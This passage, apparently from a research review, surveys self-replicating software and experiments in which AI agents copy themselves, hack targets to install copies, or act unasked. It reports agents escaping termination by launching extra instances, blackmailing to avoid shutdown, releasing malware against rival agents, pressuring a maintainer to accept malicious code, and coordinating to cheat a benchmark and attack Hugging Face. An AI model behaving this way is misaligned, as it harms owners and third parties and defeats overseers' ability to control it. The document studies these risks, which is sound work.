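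The closest thing to an exception is a recollection by Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer who worked at a laboratory in Livermore, California, around 1970. Spafford relates that Benford and other scientists there noticed "bad code" reproducing itself among the laboratory's computers and eventually reaching the Arpanet. Benford then deliberately wrote some self-copying programs and found it surprisingly easy. If the original code really began copying itself through a programming error, it would be a case of self-replication arising unplanned on real machines. But I would not put much weight on the account, because Benford told it to Spafford many years later and it does not explain what the code was or how it copied itself. The code might have been an ordinary faulty program that people kept passing on.

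There is better evidence that accidents can change replicators that people have already written. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a version of CIH, a Windows 95 virus, that arose when part of its code became corrupted. (Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to other programs or files.) The virus did not need the damaged part to copy itself, so it could still spread, and most antivirus programs no longer recognised it.

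A bug in Microsoft Word produced thousands more such variants by randomly corrupting macro viruses, which are written in the simple programming language that Word documents can contain. The original viruses included instructions to carry on after an error, so Word often skipped the damaged parts. A corrupted virus could still reproduce as long as the one command that copied it survived. If a virus had 50 commands and only one was essential, for instance, corrupting one at random would leave its ability to copy itself intact 98% of the time.

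Replicators have also combined by accident. A virus called Pinfi sometimes infected worms, and the worms then carried it to new computers. Security software did not always recognise the combination, which helped both programs survive. When two macro viruses infected the same document, their code could merge.

These cases involve inherited variation, which gave some variants an advantage. In that limited sense, natural selection has already acted on malicious software outside the laboratory. But the changes mostly hid abilities the programs already had or broke parts they didn't need. Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no program that had evolved substantially new abilities by itself, only of some failed attempts to write one that would.

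They think the main obstacle is that machine code is brittle. Experiments with simulated organisms suggest evolution works best when 10% to 40% of changes do no harm, but in programs for ordinary PC processors only a fraction of a percent are harmless. This supports Ray's worry about real machine code, even though short replicators have since arisen in simulated Z80 code. A few bytes that copy themselves can appear by chance, but random changes are much less likely to improve a long program.

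Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malicious programs could get round this by borrowing working pieces of other software, since such additions would often be harmless. They also think the programs would have enough time to evolve new abilities. In one experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance, and a computer virus could go through that many in weeks.

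I doubt that this comparison holds for a fast worm. If every infected computer is equally likely to make the next infection, by the time a worm has spread from one machine to 75,000, the average copy is about a dozen generations from the original. After that, few machines are left to infect, so reproduction nearly stops. A worm such as Mirai, which keeps losing machines and infecting others, would have more generations to evolve in. A worm driven by an AI model might not need as many generations, because the model could work out changes deliberately.

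Recorded worms have therefore often spread in ways nobody planned, but almost none arose by accident. The record may undercount accidental worms, because people record the ones that cause trouble. An accidental replicator would probably copy itself badly and die out on a few machines, and whoever noticed it might take it for an ordinary fault. According to Eichin and Rochlis, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar mistake with the Morris worm. They noticed it on its first evening, decided it was a program of their own that had run out of control, stopped it and went out to dinner.

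## Tests of AI models told to copy themselves

An ordinary computer worm can enter only the kinds of machine its author prepared it for, and a patch installed on enough machines can stop it spreading. An AI agent might examine an unfamiliar machine, work out how to run there and try something else if its first idea failed. Since 2024 several research groups have tested this by telling agents to copy themselves and counting the working copies. Because the agents were told to do it, the success rates measure how well they can copy themselves, not how likely they are to try without being told.

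Reported success rates run from 0% to 90%, partly because the research groups supplied very different things in advance. Some gave the agent a second machine that it could already use, while others made it gain access to one itself. In some tests the agent copied itself, and in others it installed a different, weaker model.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two AI models had made complete copies of themselves. They gave each model ten trials. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

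In a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 agents, each built on a different model. They mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop whenever OpenAI switched them off. Each agent had to move its weights and scaffolding to a second machine, install any missing software and start a copy that could run without the original. The researchers did not tell the agents how to do this, and 11 of the 32 succeeded.

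Larger models succeeded more often, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each rate is rough because it comes from only ten trials. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some of the 21 agents that never succeeded may also have been able to copy themselves.

OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on separate parts of the self-copying task and found that the models could do few of them. Pan and colleagues got better results from models that ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public leaderboards. Their scaffolding may explain some of the difference, since it made the model plan three steps ahead and note what it still lacked. But the scaffolding was general-purpose software, not designed for copying.

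The Fudan results are evidence against the narrower version of the design claim, that somebody has to build in the ability to replicate. The ability appeared only in models above a certain score on a broad benchmark, which suggests that it came with general skill at reasoning and following instructions. The results don't contradict the wider version, that replication depends on human design in some way, because people built the models, the scaffolding and the second machine.

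In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Their test suite, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, many of which use simulated versions of services such as payment processors. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly.

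AISI explains that the tests work best as evidence that a model cannot replicate itself. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can do each task separately might still fail to complete them all. For example, a model that succeeds at each of four steps half the time would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

RepliBench's scores also allow for repeated attempts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families with ten attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed only about 7% of the time to have an even chance of at least one success in ten. An agent could make use of such a low rate only if it could fail and retry without giving itself away.

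### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, the research group Palisade tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent had to break into a second machine, install a model and scaffolding there, and get the new model to answer questions. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack. They had given that machine one simple weakness, no defences, and enough memory and disk space for the copy.

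The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are private, and instead installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. The success rates in the table exclude the runs in which models refused to take part.

| Model directing the copying | Model copied | Working copies | Success rate | Runs including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 36 |
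| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 26 |
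| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 59 |

Some models' success rates fall by more than half if refusals count as failures, from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. But the refusals were inconsistent and depended on the wording of the request, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

The rise from 6% to 81% across the Claude models came mostly from improvement at installing large software on an unfamiliar machine. All three versions gained full control of the target in nearly every run, so hacking ability explains little of the rise. Opus 4 then moved the model's files across in only 8 of its 36 runs, whereas Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36.

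In a separate demonstration, Palisade set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt and did not intervene again. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. Each agent also forwarded the original prompt to its copy. The agents therefore used the prompt both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, just as von Neumann's machine uses its tape.

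The researchers had put a weak, well-equipped target at every step and made the same name always lead to the next one. The chain shows that a copy can be a complete replicator, but one run is not enough to tell how often such chains work. In repeated tests on isolated parts of a server, the larger Qwen3.5-122B attacked three machines with different weaknesses and succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of attempts. At those rates, a chain through all three, with one attempt at each, would work about once in a thousand tries.

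### How many attempts a copy needs

An agent's reproduction number, the average number of copies it leaves, depends on both its success rate and how many attempts it can make. If it succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts and makes A attempts before someone removes it, it leaves pA copies on average. It must leave at least one to replace itself, so A must be at least 1/p. At a success rate of 6%, each copy must make about 17 attempts before its removal. Even then, all 17 would fail about 35% of the time, so the population would last only if other copies did better than average.

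The 6% is uncertain because it comes from two successes in 36 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate between about 1.5% and 18%, so the number of attempts needed could be between about 6 and 65. At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, three attempts would be enough.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 81% of the time, so it needs little more than one attempt on average. But the copy it makes is of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds at most 19% of the time and so needs at least five. After the first generation, the population would grow or shrink according to Qwen's abilities, unless Claude kept directing the work from its maker's servers, where the maker could cut it off.

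A copy could have time to make many attempts before anyone detects it. The copies in Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes each, so 17 attempts would take around 15 hours. Palisade quotes a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. In ten days a copy could make nearly 270 attempts and, at a 6% success rate, produce about 16 new copies.

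But it would need nearly 270 suitable targets to do so. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, a step it did not test. If only one machine in a thousand were as vulnerable and well equipped as the test targets, a copy with a 6% success rate would have to try about 17,000 machines, on average, to make one new copy.

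Whether the copies would spread also depends on how quickly defenders would remove them, which none of the tests measured. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, if each success adds one agent, a population with a 6% success rate grows only when the chance of removal during each attempt is below 6%. If nobody removes any copies, the population grows at any success rate above zero.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

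*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that a group led from the University of Toronto built around an open-weight model and ran in a sealed-off network for a week at a time. The network had 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

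The model examined each machine, suggested a weakness and tried to exploit it, rather than working from a fixed list of attacks. Over 15 runs, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and put working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

About 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and 88% of those led to a copy, so each copy took roughly three attempts. When one copy failed to take control of a machine, others tried again later. If every attempt had the same independent 44% chance, three would gain control of a machine 82% of the time, and a week of retrying would leave almost no machine untouched. But about a third of the machines never received a copy, so some must have been much harder than others for this model. The worm spread steadily at first rather than exponentially, though a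 network of 33 machines has little room for exponential growth. It slowed as the easier machines ran out.

Earlier worms stop when people patch the few flaws they use, but the Toronto worm could switch to different ones. It could also use flaws that became public only after the model's training. Given published information about such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one flaw therefore removes only one of its routes, although each remaining route also depends on a flaw that somebody could fix.

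The researchers also designed a good deal of the worm's replication process themselves. The model made repeated mistakes when it tried to install copies, so they wrote special tools for that step. The model had those tools when it achieved the 88% success rate, so the worm is a weaker test of unplanned ability than Palisade's agents, which used general-purpose scaffolding.

The worm also supplied less of its own computing power than the term "self-sustaining" suggests. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to be powerful enough to run the model, and copies on the other 28 were to send their queries to those five. In the main runs, though, the model ran entirely on a pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a new machine with its own graphics processor and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The main runs are therefore good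 evidence about moving between machines, but only indirect evidence that the worm could have supplied its own computing power throughout, which would probably have been slower.

Nobody tried to remove the copies. Guan and colleagues left out ways of hiding the worm to avoid making it useful to criminals. They therefore could not measure how long it would last if people were looking for it.

### Fifteen television boxes

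Most computers on the internet cannot run a capable AI model, which would protect them from a replicator that has to carry one. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on whether cheap household devices could run one together. Based on several separate experiments, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices.

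In one test, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided the model Gemma4-26B among them. Each box held two of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. This showed that the boxes could run the model, but not that the model could install itself on them, because people did the dividing and installing.

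Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from hobby boards and Apple computers to specialised data centre chips. Ordinary malware fails at this step on machines its author did not foresee.

The test that came closest to replication used eight simulated Android devices in a closed network. An agent started on one device and had to reach the others through a connection that the researchers had left open without a password, then set up a working model on each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 covered all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle without GLM-5.2's help.

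But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a ninetieth of its size. The installed models could not have continued the spread if the server had been switched off, so in Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the population of replicators never grew.

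A television-box replicator can work only if the smallest model able to complete the whole cycle fits on the devices. At present it does not, as Zhou and Freeman acknowledge in passages quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). They expected models with up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. That forecast relies on a general index of AI ability, and ability at copying may not improve as fast. Small models can already do many of the separate steps but make mistakes when they have to do them in sequence, a weakness that RepliBench's method could not rule out.

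### Notes for the next generation

Zhou and Freeman also let each copy leave notes for its successor about what had gone wrong during installation and how to fix it. The notes raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

The notes are a form of inheritance. Unlike a random change to von Neumann's tape, which usually does harm, a note records something an agent has already tried. A line of agents could therefore improve within a few generations, without anybody retraining the model or waiting for helpful random changes. The improvement depends on later copies meeting similar machines, and copies would inherit wrong advice as easily as good advice. The weights stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how far notes alone could extend a model's original abilities.

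### Could something so slow spread?

Anthropic estimated that Gemma4-26B, running at the speed of the television boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware, whereas the Slammer worm's population doubled in 8.5 seconds. But even a slow replicator can spread if people take longer to remove it than it takes to copy itself.

The Mirai outbreak gives some idea of how fast people clean up household devices. In figures that Anthropic cites, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, and 74% disappeared when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappear at a steady rate, half would be gone in about four days with quarantine and about seven days without it. A population grows only if it doubles in less time than it takes for half of it to be removed.

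If a group of 15 boxes could reuse the solution for one box to set up another 15 identical boxes in the time it takes to work out one, the group would double every three to six days. That is fast enough to outpace the slower clean-up but, over most of that range, not the quarantine. If the group had to work out every box afresh, doubling would take at least 44 days, and the population would die out under either the clean-up or the quarantine. Both estimates assume that more vulnerable boxes are always within reach and that every attempt works, so real growth would be slower.

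Spreading to more devices would also add little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hacked devices, included more than two million at its peak. Anthropic estimates that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but the copies' combined output would only match that of about 40 high-end data centre processors. Tom's Hardware says that sending the weights between devices and running models split across them would create so much traffic that defenders could easily notice it. A replicator might reduce this traffic by leaving most of the devices without a model, as the Toronto worm did.

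### The critics' case

Several critics objected to the word "self-replicating". Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes a post by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who called the engineering interesting but noted that the network was simulated, its connections had no passwords and the capable model ran elsewhere.

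These criticisms are right about what Anthropic demonstrated. Anthropic itself said that the open connections made its result an upper bound on real-world success. But the criticisms apply less to Palisade's chain, in which each copy contained the whole model and made the next copy. The best evidence so far for complete replication involves powerful servers, while the household devices are mainly evidence about where replication might go next.

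Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who helped write the main study of Mirai, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will look as Anthropic describes. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he argues that dividing one model among many devices differs from what a worm does, because no device receives a full copy. He thinks a real attack would more likely give each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

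Bailey's version would be easier to spread, because the small program could move quickly and run almost anywhere. It would also have a weak point, because the small programs could no longer adapt if defenders found the machines running the model. Guan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which a few machines ran the model for many others. Copies that lost one of these machines could switch to another, so the population had a limited number of weak points instead of a single one.

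He also doubts that this is a new kind of threat. Mirai already ran on many different devices, but people had to adapt it to each new type. An AI model could take over that work, which would change how much work attack and defence take without making new kinds of attack possible. Easier adaptation could still make a large difference to spread. Mirai stopped growing partly because it ran short of devices its code could infect, and a replicator that could adapt to unfamiliar devices would have more of them to infect.

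The easy targets are a more serious problem for applying these results to the outside world. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" in comments to The Guardian, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the outcome much less frightening. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new machine would be very noticeable.

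Palisade answers that large transfers are routine in places that run AI models, which also have suitable hardware. The smaller models in its tests need less disk space than Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up 119 gigabytes. Some agents also downloaded the weights from a public website without anyone suggesting it, so no large file had to leave the original machine. This answer is more convincing for a data centre than for an ordinary office. Palisade also argues that its main contribution concerns copying after a break-in, and that AI models are getting better at hacking anyway. That may well be true, but a test with defenders present would be far more convincing than considering the two trends separately.

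Not all the critics doubt the timing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected serious worry to begin in the summer of 2027, some months later than Anthropic did. Bailey advises keeping devices up to date, isolating them from one another and using good passwords, because badly behaved agents would struggle against well-protected devices too.

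### Which barriers remain

In 2024 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, described rogue replication, a scenario in which agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. According to Palisade, METR treated it as a distinct kind of threat. The four areas in RepliBench are convenient for checking how much of the scenario agents can now carry out.

Obtaining the weights is now a barrier only for private models. A private model that went rogue would have to smuggle out its own weights or build a substitute, and then find much more powerful hardware to run on. It could instead install an open-weight model, as Claude did in Palisade's tests, but its successors would be a different and usually weaker system.

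Installing a copy has become much easier for AI models. Opus 4.6 succeeded in most of its attempts, and the Toronto worm installed its model on new hardware about two times in three. According to Palisade, AISI's measure of the abilities needed for replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Whether agents could obtain computers is harder to judge. Every test that required a break-in used targets that researchers had made vulnerable, and none measured how often agents would find such machines on the open internet. An agent might also rent its computers. Palisade puts the price of a machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. A copy that earned more than that could pay for its own machine and save up for another. It would need to earn and pay without being traced to someone who could close its account, and RepliBench tested such skills only against simulated services.

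Survival is the least tested part of the scenario. Palisade stopped its chain after three copies, and the Toronto and Anthropic tests took place in closed networks where no one was hunting for the agents. A population spread across many owners and countries would have no single off switch, but Mirai had none either, and it shrank as people cleaned their devices. Measuring how well an agent could replace lost copies, move to new machines and change its methods against active defenders would do most to settle whether its reproduction number could stay above 1. The scenario also requires agents to start copying themselves without being told to. Pan and colleagues report some cases of copying without an explicit instruction, but all the success rates given above come from agents told to make copies.

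As the measured abilities rose, two leading developers gave them less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks that can delay a release to a list of research topics.

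## AI agents that copied or organised themselves without being told to

An argument older than today's AI models gives a reason to expect that many agents would copy themselves without being told to.

### Why almost any goal might lead to copying

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so it would have a reason to resist. More computers would help it play better, and copies on other machines would protect it if any one machine were lost. Omohundro expected that, unless its designers took precautions, the robot would break into other computers and copy itself, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving or multiplying. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals because they help achieve many other goals.

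The argument makes copying worthwhile only in some cases. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing its computer before it finishes a task. With two extra copies, each facing the same risk independently, the chance of losing all three is only 0.1%. But someone may notice the unauthorised copies and shut them down along with the original. If the chance of that is more than about 10%, the agent is more likely to finish the task if it stays alone. Copying also helps little if the task takes only ten minutes, because the agent is unlikely to lose its computer in that time.

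The usual reply to Omohundro is that he assumed a system that has a lasting goal and picks whatever actions best serve it. Developers train current models rather than writing goals into them, and training might produce a model that finishes its task and stops, or one that avoids unauthorised copying even when copying would help. It might also produce something closer to Omohundro's chess robot. Omohundro allowed for precautions, so the disagreement is largely about what training instils in practice.

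Some evidence suggests that training can give AI models instrumental goals. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that models trained by trial and error with rewards may develop intermediate goals, including self-replication. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Those scenarios were artificial, and avoiding shutdown is different from self-replication.

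### Copying to keep a service running

Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave agents a job without mentioning copying. Each agent ran as an online service on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs a chosen number of instances of a program across a pool of computers. An agent could change that number with an ordinary command, and each extra instance of its service was a copy of the agent.

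The tests covered 18 models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, which makes 21 entries. Each entry had ten trials in each of two situations.

In the heavy-load situation, the service's response time rose to three times the healthy limit. The agent's instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to bring the load back down, and three instances were enough. In the termination situation, an automatic process kept removing instances of the service to free up computers, while the agent was instructed to keep the service continuously available. The full solution, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape, was to start at least three instances of a separate service that the process would leave alone.

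In each situation, 18 of the 21 entries made copies in at least one trial. Under heavy load, 14 entries sometimes made more copies than the task needed, and 11 did so under threat of termination. Seven entries escaped at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in seven of its ten trials without extended reasoning.

| Model | Trials with too many copies, heavy load | Trials with too many copies, threat of termination |
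|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B almost swap places between the two columns. A model's restraint in one situation therefore poorly predicts its behaviour in another, which makes propensity much harder to measure than capability.

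Zhang and colleagues combine their results into a risk score, S × (O + C)/2. S is the share of trials in which the agent made a copy, O is the share in which it made too many, and C is its total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score includes both O and C because an agent may rarely make too many copies but make far too many when it does. Under heavy load, GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial, but its total was 38. The other nine trials can account for at most 18 of these, so that one trial must have produced at least 20. The totals are harder to interpret in the termination situation. Qwen-2.5-72B made copies in eight of those trials but has a total of zero, so the total there seems to include only excess copies.

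In a further test under heavy load, the researchers told four models to fix the load but forbade them to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, run without written reasoning, still copied itself in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. (Zhang and colleagues' figures for Sonnet 4 contradict their statement that the Claude models stopped altogether.) These copies are the study's best evidence of an unplanned decision to copy, because the agents made them despite an explicit restriction. However, the agents could hardly obey both instructions, and copying satisfied one of them.

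The researchers then warned that they would shut down and replace any agent that failed. With this warning, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two of them instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that self-preservation can override restrictions, but differences this small in ten trials could easily be due to chance.

### Self-replication or ordinary administration?

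A system administrator would probably regard most of this copying as routine. Kubernetes can add instances by a fixed rule when the load rises, and an agent that does the same has done its job. Its operators gave it a goal and the means to add copies, even though they did not tell it to copy itself.

The copies still count as replication in the broad sense, since the agents brought about copies of themselves that nobody had specifically requested. But one extra instance is not much of a danger. An agent would be more worrying if it made far more copies than it needed, kept them after the need had passed, made them against orders, or made copies that went on to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured how far agents exceeded the number of copies they needed and tested whether they made copies against orders. Their scores don't cover whether agents removed spare instances once the load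 fell or whether any copy made another, so a reproduction number can't be calculated from them.

The copies also depended on the cluster's owner, who supplied the computers, the permissions and the command that did the copying. For private models such as Claude, a copy consisted only of the agent's software and settings, while the model stayed on its developer's servers.

Some agents copied the wrong program. In one case, Qwen3-8B misidentified the first service in an alphabetical list as its own and added instances of that service. An agent trying to survive would presumably have checked which service was its own.

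Zhang and colleagues defend their set-up by pointing out that many individual developers give agents this much access to their own clusters, without the controls that large companies use. They mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding instances on a user's cluster indefinitely. That would be a small case of unplanned runaway growth, but a passing mention is weak evidence for it.

In February 2026 the same laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a test of self-replication under persistent threats of termination. The report covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the new test checks for both escapes and excessive use of resources. The earlier study's four authors all worked on the report, so it extends their approach to newer models but is not an independent check of that approach.

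### Tests that found no spontaneous attempts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously, although the institute's measure of replication ability had risen from 5% to 60%. The institute also found that the five best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

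These findings are consistent with Zhang and colleagues'. In the Shanghai tests, copying was an obvious way to do the assigned job, whereas a spontaneous attempt would have to come from the agent's own aims. The evidence so far fits the view that agents copy themselves when a task gives them a reason to, but do not otherwise look for opportunities to do so.

A test that finds no attempts also doesn't rule out rare ones. If 1,000 runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 agents would make about 30 attempts.

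The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, claimed more broadly that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That stopped being true in 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test of hacking ability. Agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and turned off some safety filters for the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions.

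In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that instances of the model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Coordination and attempted sabotage are different from self-copying, but the incident weakens any argument that agents will not replicate because they never do harmful things unasked.

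### Self-copying programs from agents in conflict

Agents can also write self-replicating programs without copying themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None of them had any information about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

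Every model soon treated the others as if they were obstructing it on purpose. Agents locked one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. They also released self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic does not say how many runs this happened in. With only four machines, the malware had little room to spread.

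AI agents wrote these self-copying programs without being asked to. The programs refute the design claim if it requires a human designer for each replicator, but not if an AI agent can be the designer. Copying was presumably useful because a program with several copies is harder for a rival to delete. Omohundro's reasoning about survival applies here to a tool instead of to the agent that made it.

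The models handled these conflicts very differently. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the goals their users had assigned. Every model faced the same situation, so the difference came from the models themselves. That supports the reply that an agent's pursuit of its goal depends on its training.

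Anthropic also found that instances of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents sharing a queue with limited capacity all requested slots for their jobs again and again, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. So if one instance would copy itself in some situation, many others probably would too. A population formed this way might start with hundreds of members, which would remove one of the main obstacles to reaching a critical population.

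### Organisation without copying

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves on a large scale without copying themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

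Perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked for help there, and its request grew into the main message board. Within three hours 53 agents had posted on it, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

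In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, the group grew by recruiting agents that were already running. But it could recruit only agents OpenAI supplied, and many joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget. The successor directed hundreds of agents, which often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

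Agents also worked out rules for sharing resources, including ways to claim ownership, pause a project and veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

On 11 July the group turned to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and about 700 agents joined an attack on its systems. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about how ExploitGym scored them, 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

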